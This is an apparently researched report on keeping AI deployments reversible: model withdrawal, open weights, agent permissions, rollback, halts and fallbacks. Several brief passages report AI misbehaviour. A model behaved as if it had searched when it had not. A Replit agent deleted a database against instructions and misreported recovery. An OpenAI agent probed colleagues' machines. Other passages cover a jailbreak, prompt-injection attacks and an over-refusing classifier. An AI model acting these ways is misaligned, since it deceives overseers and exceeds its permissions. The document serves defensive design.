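These results are good but not good enough to replace real use. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although it was usually more accurate where the rate changed substantially. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce. But the method also includes an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, which would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do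 it. That is only one case, though, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Agents are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing, and running an untested model on the real ones could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A third model, asked to pick out the real session, was wrong only 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra help. It was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing, when the imitating model had copies of the original code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

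OpenAI doesn't expect simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The conversations also come from people using an older model, so they can't show what users will ask of a more capable one or how users will react to its answers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists simulation alongside fixed tests, adversarial audits and monitoring of staff use.

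## Keeping the weights so that a model can be withdrawn

OpenAI could return everyone to the earlier version of GPT-4o because every copy ran on servers that it or its cloud partner controlled. If users had been running their own copies, OpenAI could only have published the earlier version and asked them to switch.

### What the host of a model controls

Suppose the online retailer's agent uses a hosted model to draft a reply to a customer. The retailer's software sends the customer's message to the developer, along with the name of a model and a key that identifies the retailer's account. The developer's servers check the key, match the name to a particular version of the model, and screen the message for prohibited uses. They then pass the message to chips that have loaded that version's weights from storage. The developer sends back only the reply and keeps the weights.

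The developer can intervene at any of these points by cancelling the key, matching the name to a different version, tightening the screening or clearing the weights from the chips. None of these steps deletes the stored copy, so the developer can bring the model back later.

A model name may refer to one fixed version or to whichever version the developer currently recommends. If the retailer uses the second kind of name, it gets rollbacks automatically, but it also gets every faulty update. With a fixed version, the retailer avoids unexpected changes but has to change its own software when the developer withdraws that version.

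The options that O'Brien and colleagues list fall into five groups. Each works only if the developer has something else in place, and the last column of the table adds that requirement.

| Restriction on | Examples | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block people who have misused the model, or admit only an approved list | To know who the users are |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | A count of use by each account |
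| Capabilities and features | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, stop customers training their own variants | To know which feature is causing the harm |
| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, cut off outside tools | To know what customers do with the model |
| All access (shutdown) | Take the model off the market, power off its servers, bar its return until an independent review | Something for customers to fall back on |

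Developers can combine restrictions. For example, a company could let outside auditors keep full access to the model while preventing everyone else from training variants of it. Software can also impose a restriction automatically, which suits failures that spread faster than people can respond. O'Brien and colleagues want staff to be able to impose restrictions manually too, because an automatic trigger may miss a problem that its designers didn't anticipate.

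In one invented scenario, the weights of a capable model leak, and people use it to write attacks that defeat the filters on another company's hosted model. That company considers keeping approved customers connected, but it fears that attackers will break into those customers' accounts, so it cuts off everyone. A developer can restrict some users and not others only if it can tell them apart. Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026.

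### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending software against attack.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon alerted administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

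At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still legally use them, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government seems to have wanted this. A US official told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the goal was to take the models offline (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

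The 90-minute deadline reported in the press probably refers to a demand made by phone, before there was a written order, and Anthropic didn't meet it. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm, more than four hours before the directive arrived, and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) of the same time limit. The Decoder, summarising Axios, counted the 90 minutes from the directive instead, apparently by mistake. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mentions no deadline.

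Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. His log shows a normal answer at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the directive. The cut-off took about a minute at most on his account, so nearly all the delay came before it.

Customers mostly fell back on Anthropic's older models. Willison's log includes an error message with instructions for users to switch to Claude Opus 4.8. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, but kept Opus 4.8 and two smaller Claude models running. The documented disruption is modest. Netlify, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to AI models. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a copy of Netlify's incident record, shows that Netlify reported failing requests more than six hours after the cut-off. It closed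 the incident two days later, with Fable 5 still unavailable. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote that hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access, but he names none of them in the passage that CXM (2026) quotes.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in one evening. But it provides little evidence about withdrawing a model that businesses have used for a year, because Fable 5, like Tay and Galactica, had been available for only a few days.

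Anthropic complied but objected. The directive did not explain the government's concern in any detail, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards). Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow ones would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

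Anthropic's later tests support part of its case. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But the tests don't show that the safeguards would have held against a better technique, which might have reached the much stronger hacking abilities that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share.

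On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations and for its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on July 1.

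Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the technique Amazon found, and it sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A US official told Axios that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency had rejected earlier changes as inadequate. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so it is hard to tell how much the extra work improved safety. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models for testing, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

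Anthropic acknowledged that the restored service, with its new classifier, blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model also refused basic biology questions. Still, Anthropic moved the same model from full shutdown to an approved list and then to a filter in under three weeks, which was possible only because it had the weights.

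Anthropic has proposed that developers and governments score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily attackers can use it, and how easily they can find it. An agreed score won't settle whether to withdraw a model, but it could make the next decision less improvised by giving both sides the same facts to argue about.

### Why nobody can withdraw open weights

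O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their plan because the plan's restrictions would be largely unenforceable for them. A publisher of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model that generates images from written descriptions, tried to remove it anyway.

Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B, the image collection from which the model's training data came, included links to images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures. Runway deleted its copy in late August 2024, calling this a planned retirement of old research models.

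By then people had been downloading the model for almost two years, and other users soon posted copies on the same website. The removal broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's page, which inconvenienced legitimate users for an afternoon or so until they changed the address. It did not stop anyone with a saved copy from abusing the model, and Runway had no influence over the many variants that people had already made from it.

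The *International AI Safety Report* identifies two further difficulties with open-weight models. Users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring their use. With Fable 5, Anthropic could add a classifier between the model and every user. If Anthropic had published the weights, attackers could have run the model without the classifier.

Open-weight models also limit how much a developer achieves by withdrawing a hosted one. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. If a developer withdraws a model because it is too good at hacking, attackers may be able to download an equally capable one half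 a year later. The delay still helps if software companies use it to fix vulnerabilities.

### Copies outside the developer's own servers

Large developers also sell their models through cloud companies, which run the models in their own data centres. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the June notice in which Amazon's cloud service told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Amazon did so, but Anthropic had to rely on it to act. A developer that uses cloud partners needs contracts that require them to act quickly, and a way to check that they have.

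Some customers run models on networks with no connection to the internet. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft set up GPT-4 this way for American intelligence agencies in 2024. The developer can't send a shutdown command to such a network and may not be able to see how people there are using the model. Someone inside has to carry out the withdrawal, so in practice the customer decides whether it happens.

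Sharing weights, even with a few outsiders, has led to leaks. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a model that Mistral had supplied. Keeping the weights in-house reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model.

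Resold access causes a different problem, because the weights never leave the developer. A reseller opens many accounts and passes its own customers' requests through them, so the developer doesn't know who is using the model. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Blocking users one at a time is nearly useless against such a network. Withdrawing the model entirely still works, because every request goes through the developer's servers, but it also cuts off all honest customers.

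### Keeping an earlier version runnable

Opus 4.8 was available in June because Anthropic was already serving it to customers. If the company had kept only a stored copy, bringing it back would have taken longer. To run an old model, a developer needs the weights, software that still works with them, suitable chips, and the original product's instructions and filters.

The developer also needs enough chips to run the old version. Suppose the old version handles a tenth of the developer's traffic on a tenth of its servers. If the developer withdraws the new version, the old one will receive ten times as many requests. The developer can load the old weights onto the servers it has just freed, but until then customers will face delays or errors. A developer that has never practised the switch doesn't know how long it takes.

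Weights are cheap to store, since a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on old models, the attachment some users feel to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The promise doesn't cover serving all of them to customers, because the cost and complexity of doing so rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic can therefore bring back an old model eventually, but a customer whose service has just failed needs one that is already running.

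Older models disappear from products quickly. On June 12, GitHub offered its customers Claude Sonnet 4.6 as one of the alternatives. Seven weeks later, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on September 1, including Sonnet 4.6, which would remain only for individual subscribers on annual plans. A company whose emergency plan in June relied on Sonnet 4.6 would have needed a new plan by September.

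Going back to an old version isn't always safe, because it may have the same flaw as the new one or an older flaw that attackers know well. O'Brien and colleagues therefore include the option of withdrawing earlier versions too, when a developer can't tell whether going back would solve the problem. A developer that also deletes the weights can no longer investigate what went wrong, so deletion makes sense mainly if the developer thinks someone is likely to steal the model.

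### The case for open weights

The June suspension is also a strong argument against depending on hosted models. One letter to one company took a model away from customers around the world, most of whom had done nothing wrong and had no say. Andrew Bloster, a research manager at the software security company Black Duck, says in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that security leaders worldwide are now wary of relying on models that can vanish like this. He is one commentator, but the worry is reasonable. If the retailer downloads an open-weight model, it can return to the same version years later, which makes the deployment easier for it to reverse. Nobody can take its copy away, so the deployment also becomes harder for the developer to reverse.

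Hosting also gives a few companies much power over what everyone else can do. When Fable 5 came out, people using it to build their own AI systems might get answers from a weaker model without being told. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic agreed to make the switch visible to users. It kept the restriction itself, which it could do because it ran every copy of the model. Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who proposed the opposite rule, that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research and everyone else should have access.

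Governments can use the same power. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 began in June 2026 as a limited preview under government review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that making such a process permanent would keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending against cyberattacks. Countries that fear losing access have a reason to build their own models or turn to suppliers with fewer restrictions. If they do, a withdrawal by any one developer will achieve less.

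Withholding the weights also hinders independent research. Scientists usually need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and they can't repeat an experiment on a hosted model after the developer has retired it. Developers could give selected researchers deeper access without publishing the weights, but then each company would be choosing its own critics. Having a neutral body select the researchers would reduce this problem.

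Supporters of openness add that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines and other models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that most studies of misuse hadn't measured marginal risk. The argument is convincing for a model no better than those already available for download, since withdrawing it would protect nobody. The argument is weakest for the world's most capable model, whose marginal risk is largest and hardest to estimate in advance.

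A developer can get some of the benefits of both by hosting a model first and publishing the weights later. xAI published Grok 2's weights in August 2025, about a year after users first got access. A year of hosted use can reveal serious problems while the developer can still withdraw the model, and by then the model is probably no longer at the frontier. Hosted use can't reveal what people will do after removing the safeguards. OpenAI tried to test for that before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk.

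Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, leaving less for anyone to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered material useful for making biological weapons out of the training text for models of 6.9 billion weights. The models' other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, and the filtered models resisted this far better than models with conventional safeguards. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, and an attacker with a search tool might put it there.

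Filtering suits knowledge that is rare and separable, such as how to culture a particular virus. It would be much harder to apply to hacking, because a model that can find and fix bugs in ordinary software has already learned most of what it needs to exploit them. For models with abilities like those of Mythos 5, keeping the weights is still the only dependable way to ensure they can be withdrawn.

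## Limiting what an AI agent may do on its own

When a developer withdraws a hosted model, its agents can't do anything more, but this doesn't undo the emails they have sent, the payments they have made or the records they have deleted. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that a change to the outside world can be reversed only if the action that caused it has an inverse, while the text an agent is working from can always be restored to an earlier point by cutting off the end.

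In one documented case, an OpenAI model posted its benchmark entry to GitHub, and competitors kept using its method after OpenAI had closed the submission. OpenAI reports that one later entry that built on the method came from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which a company called Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. The leaked method was useful and did little harm, but a customer list would have been just as impossible to take back.

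Few researchers have worked on rollback for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer dealt with effects outside the agent.

### Sorting actions by how far anyone can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each. The examples here come from the online retailer.

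| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act |
| Restorable | Changing an address in the retailer's own database, with the old one saved | Act, then report it |
| Compensable | Booking a courier whom the retailer can cancel for $5 | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Paying a refund to the wrong person, who must agree to return it | Ask every time |
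| Irreversible | Emailing a customer, or deleting records that have no backup | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action's reversibility class doesn't measure how much harm it could do. A birthday message can't be unsent but is harmless, while a wrong price is easy to correct but could cost the retailer a lot of money within an hour.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use. They classed 62% as "no effect" and more than half of the remaining 203 as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as more severe. Some of the disagreement was about who would have to carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might see the change before it was undone.

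A tool's name doesn't show whether its action can be undone, either. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text typed in a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and all three lost text typed in a more elaborate editor.

### One refund from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes that an $80 kettle arrived broken and that she has moved house. The agent mistakes her for another customer of the same name. It looks up that customer's order, changes the address, books a courier, orders the refund and emails a confirmation.

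The retailer can restore the other customer's address from the saved entry and cancel the courier for $5. If it holds refunds for a day before paying them, it can cancel the refund too. Once the money has arrived, the retailer has to ask for it back. The retailer can't undo the email, which has told one customer what another bought.

Two design changes would make this mistake much less harmful. If the retailer holds refunds before paying them, it can cancel a mistaken one instead of trying to recover the money. Sending the email last, after software has checked the order number against the customer's account, would prevent most misdirected confirmations.

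### Permissions, credentials and trial runs

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the permissions its task requires. A retailer's customer service agent needs to read the orders of the customer it is answering, but it doesn't need to search everyone's orders or delete an account. Companies often give an agent an employee's login instead, which lets it do everything the employee can.

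In two sessions from OpenAI's tests of its model for long tasks, the limits on the model's permissions determined how much damage it could do. In one, the model explored other machines belonging to the employee it was working for, without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter colleagues' machines. In the other, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to shut down, but the command timed out.

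Credentials are the keys and passwords that prove an agent has permission. The retailer could give the agent one that works for a single case and expires after 15 minutes, so that a forgotten or stolen credential soon becomes useless. A separate service has to issue the credentials, because otherwise the agent could keep renewing its own. Expiry doesn't cancel a payment the agent has already scheduled.

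A trial run shows what an action would change without making the change. If the retailer asks its agent to delete accounts that have been inactive for five years, and expects about 2,000, a trial run that lists 200,000 reveals the mistake before any accounts are deleted. Agents can also practise on a copy of the database. Neither method helps much with emails, because a trial run can show the text but not how the recipient will react.

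### Snapshots, logs and compensation

A snapshot is a copy of everything at one moment, while a log records each change and the value it replaced. Snapshots are simpler, but restoring one erases legitimate work done since it was taken, as Waghmare and Sufi's file tests showed. A log lets the retailer reverse one change without undoing the others.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this on a small database. They saved the old value before an agent's update, then reversed the update only if the record had not changed since. This restored the record and preserved later edits to other records. If someone had since edited the same record, the procedure left it unchanged for a person to resolve. A cruder undo deleted a table the agent had created, along with a row someone had later added to it.

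The agent shouldn't be able to alter the backups, and its claims about what can be recovered aren't reliable. In July 2025 a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor, who had told it to change nothing. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

Asking a model to work out how to undo a change is also a poor substitute for a saved copy. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested this on changes to an agent's instructions. Restoring the saved instructions brought back the old behaviour, but instructions a model had rewritten from scratch did worse by about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average success rate barely moved, but about one task in six had a different outcome, so a company that checked only the average would have thought the undo had worked. The test covered only three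 rewrites, all very similar.

Restoring an agent's files to an earlier state also requires restoring its working text. Otherwise the text may still list a refund as paid after the retailer has cancelled it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps notes on the failed attempt, so the agent is less likely to repeat it.

Engineers use compensating transactions for actions that have no exact inverse. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the method for databases in 1987 under the name "sagas". A long task is split into steps, each paired with an action that makes up for its effects. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, second and first in that order, since later steps may depend on earlier ones. In the kettle example, it would cancel the refund, then the courier, then the change of address.

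*POLAR* (2026) describes two ways to reverse what an AI agent has done. SagaLLM (2025) has a model write compensating actions, which undo or offset earlier steps, while it plans the task. STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each batch of actions and has a separate agent reverse the batch if it makes things worse. SagaLLM's approach depends on the model foreseeing what could go wrong, so a company should probably write the compensating actions for payments itself.

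### Limits on money and speed

Spending and rate limits reduce how much there is to undo if an agent goes wrong. If the retailer's only limit is $100 per refund, an agent handling 2,000 enquiries a day could still pay out $200,000 a day. A limit on the total is more useful. Suppose genuine refunds come to about $2,000 a day and the retailer allows $3,000 in any 24 hours. If the agent goes wrong at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, it can pay out at most $9,000 in that time.

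The same reasoning applies to messages. If the retailer holds each email for half an hour before sending it, it can still stop about 40 of them when somebody discovers a fault. The limits have to cover all the agents together, because a hundred agents with a limit of $3,000 each can spend $300,000 between them.

### Saving human approval for what matters

If the retailer followed Waghmare and Sufi's rule literally, a person would have to approve every email. At 30 seconds each, approving 2,000 replies a day would take almost 17 hours. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, suggest the more practical boundary of denying AI systems authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, direct control of critical resources, and the power to expand their own permissions without outside approval. Most of the retailer's emails would then need no approval.

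The retailer could require a reviewer's approval only for replies that refuse a refund, since a wrong refusal may lead a customer to throw the goods away. If one reply in 20 is a refusal, checking them all at two minutes each would take a little over three hours a day. A reviewer who knew the rules on faulty goods would have caught the mistake that went unnoticed until June.

Deciding when to ask is harder if someone is trying to misuse the agent. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded sessions, some of which contained an attack in the form of instructions hidden in text the agent would read. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

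| When the software asks for approval | Successful attacks it would have paused | Requests in 1,209 harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Before actions that look severe | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Before any change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Before what the classes require, and before data might leave | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule did better because it treated fetching a web page as a possible way for data to leak. Even so, only 119 of the 770 harmless sessions in which the agent succeeded would have finished without a request for approval. The sessions all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show whether people would have refused the harmful requests.

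### How well agents recover from a fault

An action may succeed without the agent receiving confirmation. Suppose the agent orders an $80 refund and the payment company pays, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer gets $160.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault in 12 business tasks, including subscription renewals and wire transfers. When nothing went wrong, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 succeeded in 79% of runs. The researchers then cut off the confirmation and counted how often the agents still got the right result in tasks they could otherwise complete.

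| What the software did after losing the confirmation | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Tried again | 21% |
| Tried again with a unique label on each action, which some services recognised | 33% |
| Tried again with a label that every service recognised | 97% |

A service that recognises the label performs the action once and ignores repeats. Without labels, 58% of all runs duplicated a change. When the connection failed before the change, retrying was fairly safe, and 78% of runs ended correctly.

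A more capable model does not replace duplicate protection. Two small, older Llama models recovered in 43% of runs by just trying again, about twice the rate of the newer models. With only 12 tasks tested, the percentages would probably change on others, but the gain from having every service recognise the label is large. The retailer should ask its payment company about duplicate protection before it compares models.

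### What a halt covers

OpenAI can stop a research job within 35 seconds using a system called Control Room. The system covers training, testing and data processing, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains how it works. Monitoring software sends Control Room the number of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check the number and refuse the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the servers keep temporary copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all such requests until it is working again.

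Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down a model in its public services, so the 35-second figure is not a promise to customers like the retailer.

A fast switch also needs something to trigger it. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the training run in the September incident should have stopped automatically but didn't, so staff had to end it by hand. The incident happened before OpenAI announced Control Room.

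Even in 35 seconds, an agent that acts every two seconds can take 17 more actions, and a thousand copies can take 17,000. Cutting off the model may also not stop a program the agent has already started on another company's server, because that program can run without the model. The retailer therefore needs its own ways to revoke the agent's credentials, freeze pending refunds and hold outgoing email.

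A halt can also leave work half done. Sah and colleagues interrupted four of their tasks in the middle of a change, and just retrying never produced a correct result. Checking the current state before retrying worked in 26% of runs, and all of those successes came from one task. When it is safe to wait, a halt should let the agent finish or reverse its current step. But if the agent is sending money to a criminal, the retailer should stop it at once and fix any unfinished work afterwards.

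### Restrictions that no longer restrict anything

A halt or a revoked permission may work and still not prevent harm. Han and Boyle call such a restriction "operable but ineffective". In their delivery example, the supervisor could still withhold routes, but the agents no longer needed new ones.

They define a group of agents as reversible if an authorised supervisor can take away something the group is able to do, keep it from coming back as the agents adapt, and later restore useful work under fresh authority. The supervisor sets a maximum risk *ε* that the prohibited effect occurs and a minimum level *u* of useful service. The interventions that meet both limits form the set

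*F* = {*J* : Risk(*J*) ≤ *ε* and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*}

where *J* is any intervention the supervisor has the authority to make. Risk is the worst case over a fixed period, allowing for the ways the agents might adapt. The group stays reversible as long as *F* contains at least one intervention.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer wants to be able to stop payments to accounts under investigation for fraud, with a risk of at most 1%, while still handling 90% of its ordinary work. In January only the refund agent can pay customers, so revoking its payment permission is enough. By June the retailer has added a complaints agent that can issue credit, and the refund agent passes difficult cases to it.

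| Intervention | Risk in January | Risk in June | Ordinary work that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the refund agent's payment permission | 0.5% | 30% | 95% |
| Have the payment system check every account | 0.5% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Shut down all the agents | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the retailer has only the first and last options, it loses reversibility by June, even though no agent has exceeded its permissions. Shutting everything down would still prevent the payments, but it wouldn't meet the requirement to keep working. The check in the payment system works because all the money passes through it. The retailer has to install it before the complaints agent starts work.

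Han and Boyle report no test results, but they propose an experiment that would start several groups of agents from the same history, let them share and remember different things, and then impose the same restriction on each group. They also recommend recording what each restriction depends on and which changes should prompt a new test. For the retailer, giving any agent a new way to pay customers would be such a change. A missing record can be a problem even when the restriction works, because the supervisor has no good grounds for relying on the restriction.

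### What the limits cost

All these limits slow work down. Holding refunds for a day makes every honest customer wait, and a short-lived credential can expire halfway through a long task. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-task model deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting them to reduce needless interruptions.

Frequent requests for approval also make people careless. If only one reply in 200 is wrong, a reviewer soon learns to click "approve" without checking. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the requests they see. This doesn't show whether they read the requests carefully, because most may well have been fine. Anthropic had more success with reducing the need to ask. In its own use, confining the agent to approved files and network addresses cut requests by 84%.

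People also widen permissions for convenience. An employee who has approved the same action 30 times will want to allow it permanently, and OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a setting nicknamed "yolo" that turns off approval requests. Shu and Wei argue that competition pushes whole organisations to loosen control too, because human review takes paid staff time while its benefits are hard to see. They support this with a theoretical model and no data, but the incentive they describe is real.

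Rare errors add up when an agent acts often, even if a low error rate makes checks look unnecessary. An agent that takes 1,000 independent actions a day, each with a one in 100,000 risk of causing an irreversible loss, has about a 97% chance of causing at least one within a year. It also has a 74% chance of causing none in its first month, when an impatient manager is likely to question whether the checks are still needed.

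The retailer can make temporary exceptions easier to grant than permanent ones. An employee might widen the agent's permissions for an afternoon, after which they would revert automatically, but a lasting change would need approval from whoever pays for the agent's mistakes.

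## Avoiding deep integration and keeping a working fallback

Limits on what an agent may do contain the damage from a single mistake, but they don't help an organisation that can no longer work without the agent. The online retailer became this dependent in two months by letting most of its staff go. It can also happen gradually, without anyone deciding that it should.

### How a model becomes hard to remove

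Suppose a bank processes a million payments a day. Fixed rules flag 2,000 of them as possible fraud, for example because a customer is sending a large sum to a new account abroad. Forty analysts each check 50 flagged payments and decide whether to release or block them.

The bank first uses an AI model to advise its analysts. For each alert, the model summarises the customer's history and estimates the probability of fraud, but an analyst still decides. If the bank removes the model, the analysts go back to reading the history themselves and work more slowly for a while.

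The estimates prove accurate, so the bank lets its payment software act on them. The software releases any payment that scores below 10% and blocks any that scores above 90%, and analysts review the rest. Other departments start using the score. The lending department's software cuts the credit limits of customers with several high scores, and another program uses the score to choose which cases to report to the authorities. If the bank removes the model, all these programs lose an input. Engineers have to find each program and supply a substitute, and another model's scores may mean something different. If the old model scored one alert in 20 above 90% and its replacement scores five in 20 that high, the software will block 500 payments a day instead of 100.

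Finally, the bank cuts the team from 40 analysts to eight, has the model screen every payment directly, and stops maintaining the old rules. If it then has to remove the model and restore the rules, the rules will produce 2,000 alerts a day for a team that can check 400. The backlog will grow by 1,600 a day until the bank hires and trains more people.

Removing the model stops being routine once other software acts on its score without a person reading it. The fraud team can then no longer remove the model on its own, because it needs help from departments that it may not know are using the score. The later job cuts make removal much harder still, but managers know they are making those cuts, whereas another program could start using the score without anyone noticing.

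The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies to document every process that depends on an outside technology supplier and to update that record after major changes. A bank could go further and require each program to register before it can read the score.

### What could take the model's place

The bank can make models easier to swap by having all its programs send their requests to one internal service, which passes them to whichever model the bank has chosen. JPMorgan built a portal for over 200,000 employees in this way. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan executive on the plan "not to be beholden to any one model provider". A shared service saves engineers from rewriting every program, but they still have to test the replacement model, because instructions that suit one model may work badly with another.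 The bank should run these tests before it needs a replacement, using past payments with known outcomes.

An interface is useful only if there is another model to connect to it. Many large companies already have several. In a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at very large companies, 81% reported using three or more model families, up from 68% in 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, ran the survey.

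A company that uses several models may still have no fallback. Costa argues that companies buy from several developers because each one's models are best at different tasks. Harvey, a legal AI company, found Google's Gemini strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 strongest at pre-trial analysis. If a company uses each model for a different job and has tested no substitutes, it depends on every supplier. The US Department of Defense awarded contracts to four developers and still came to rely on one model for some of its work. Each extra supplier also adds a security review, a data agreement and a bill to check.

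The bank could instead keep its old rules running alongside the model, without acting on their results. The rules catch less fraud, but they don't need an AI supplier and the staff understand them. The bank could also keep people who can screen payments unaided. They are expensive, but they can handle cases that neither the rules nor a second model can.

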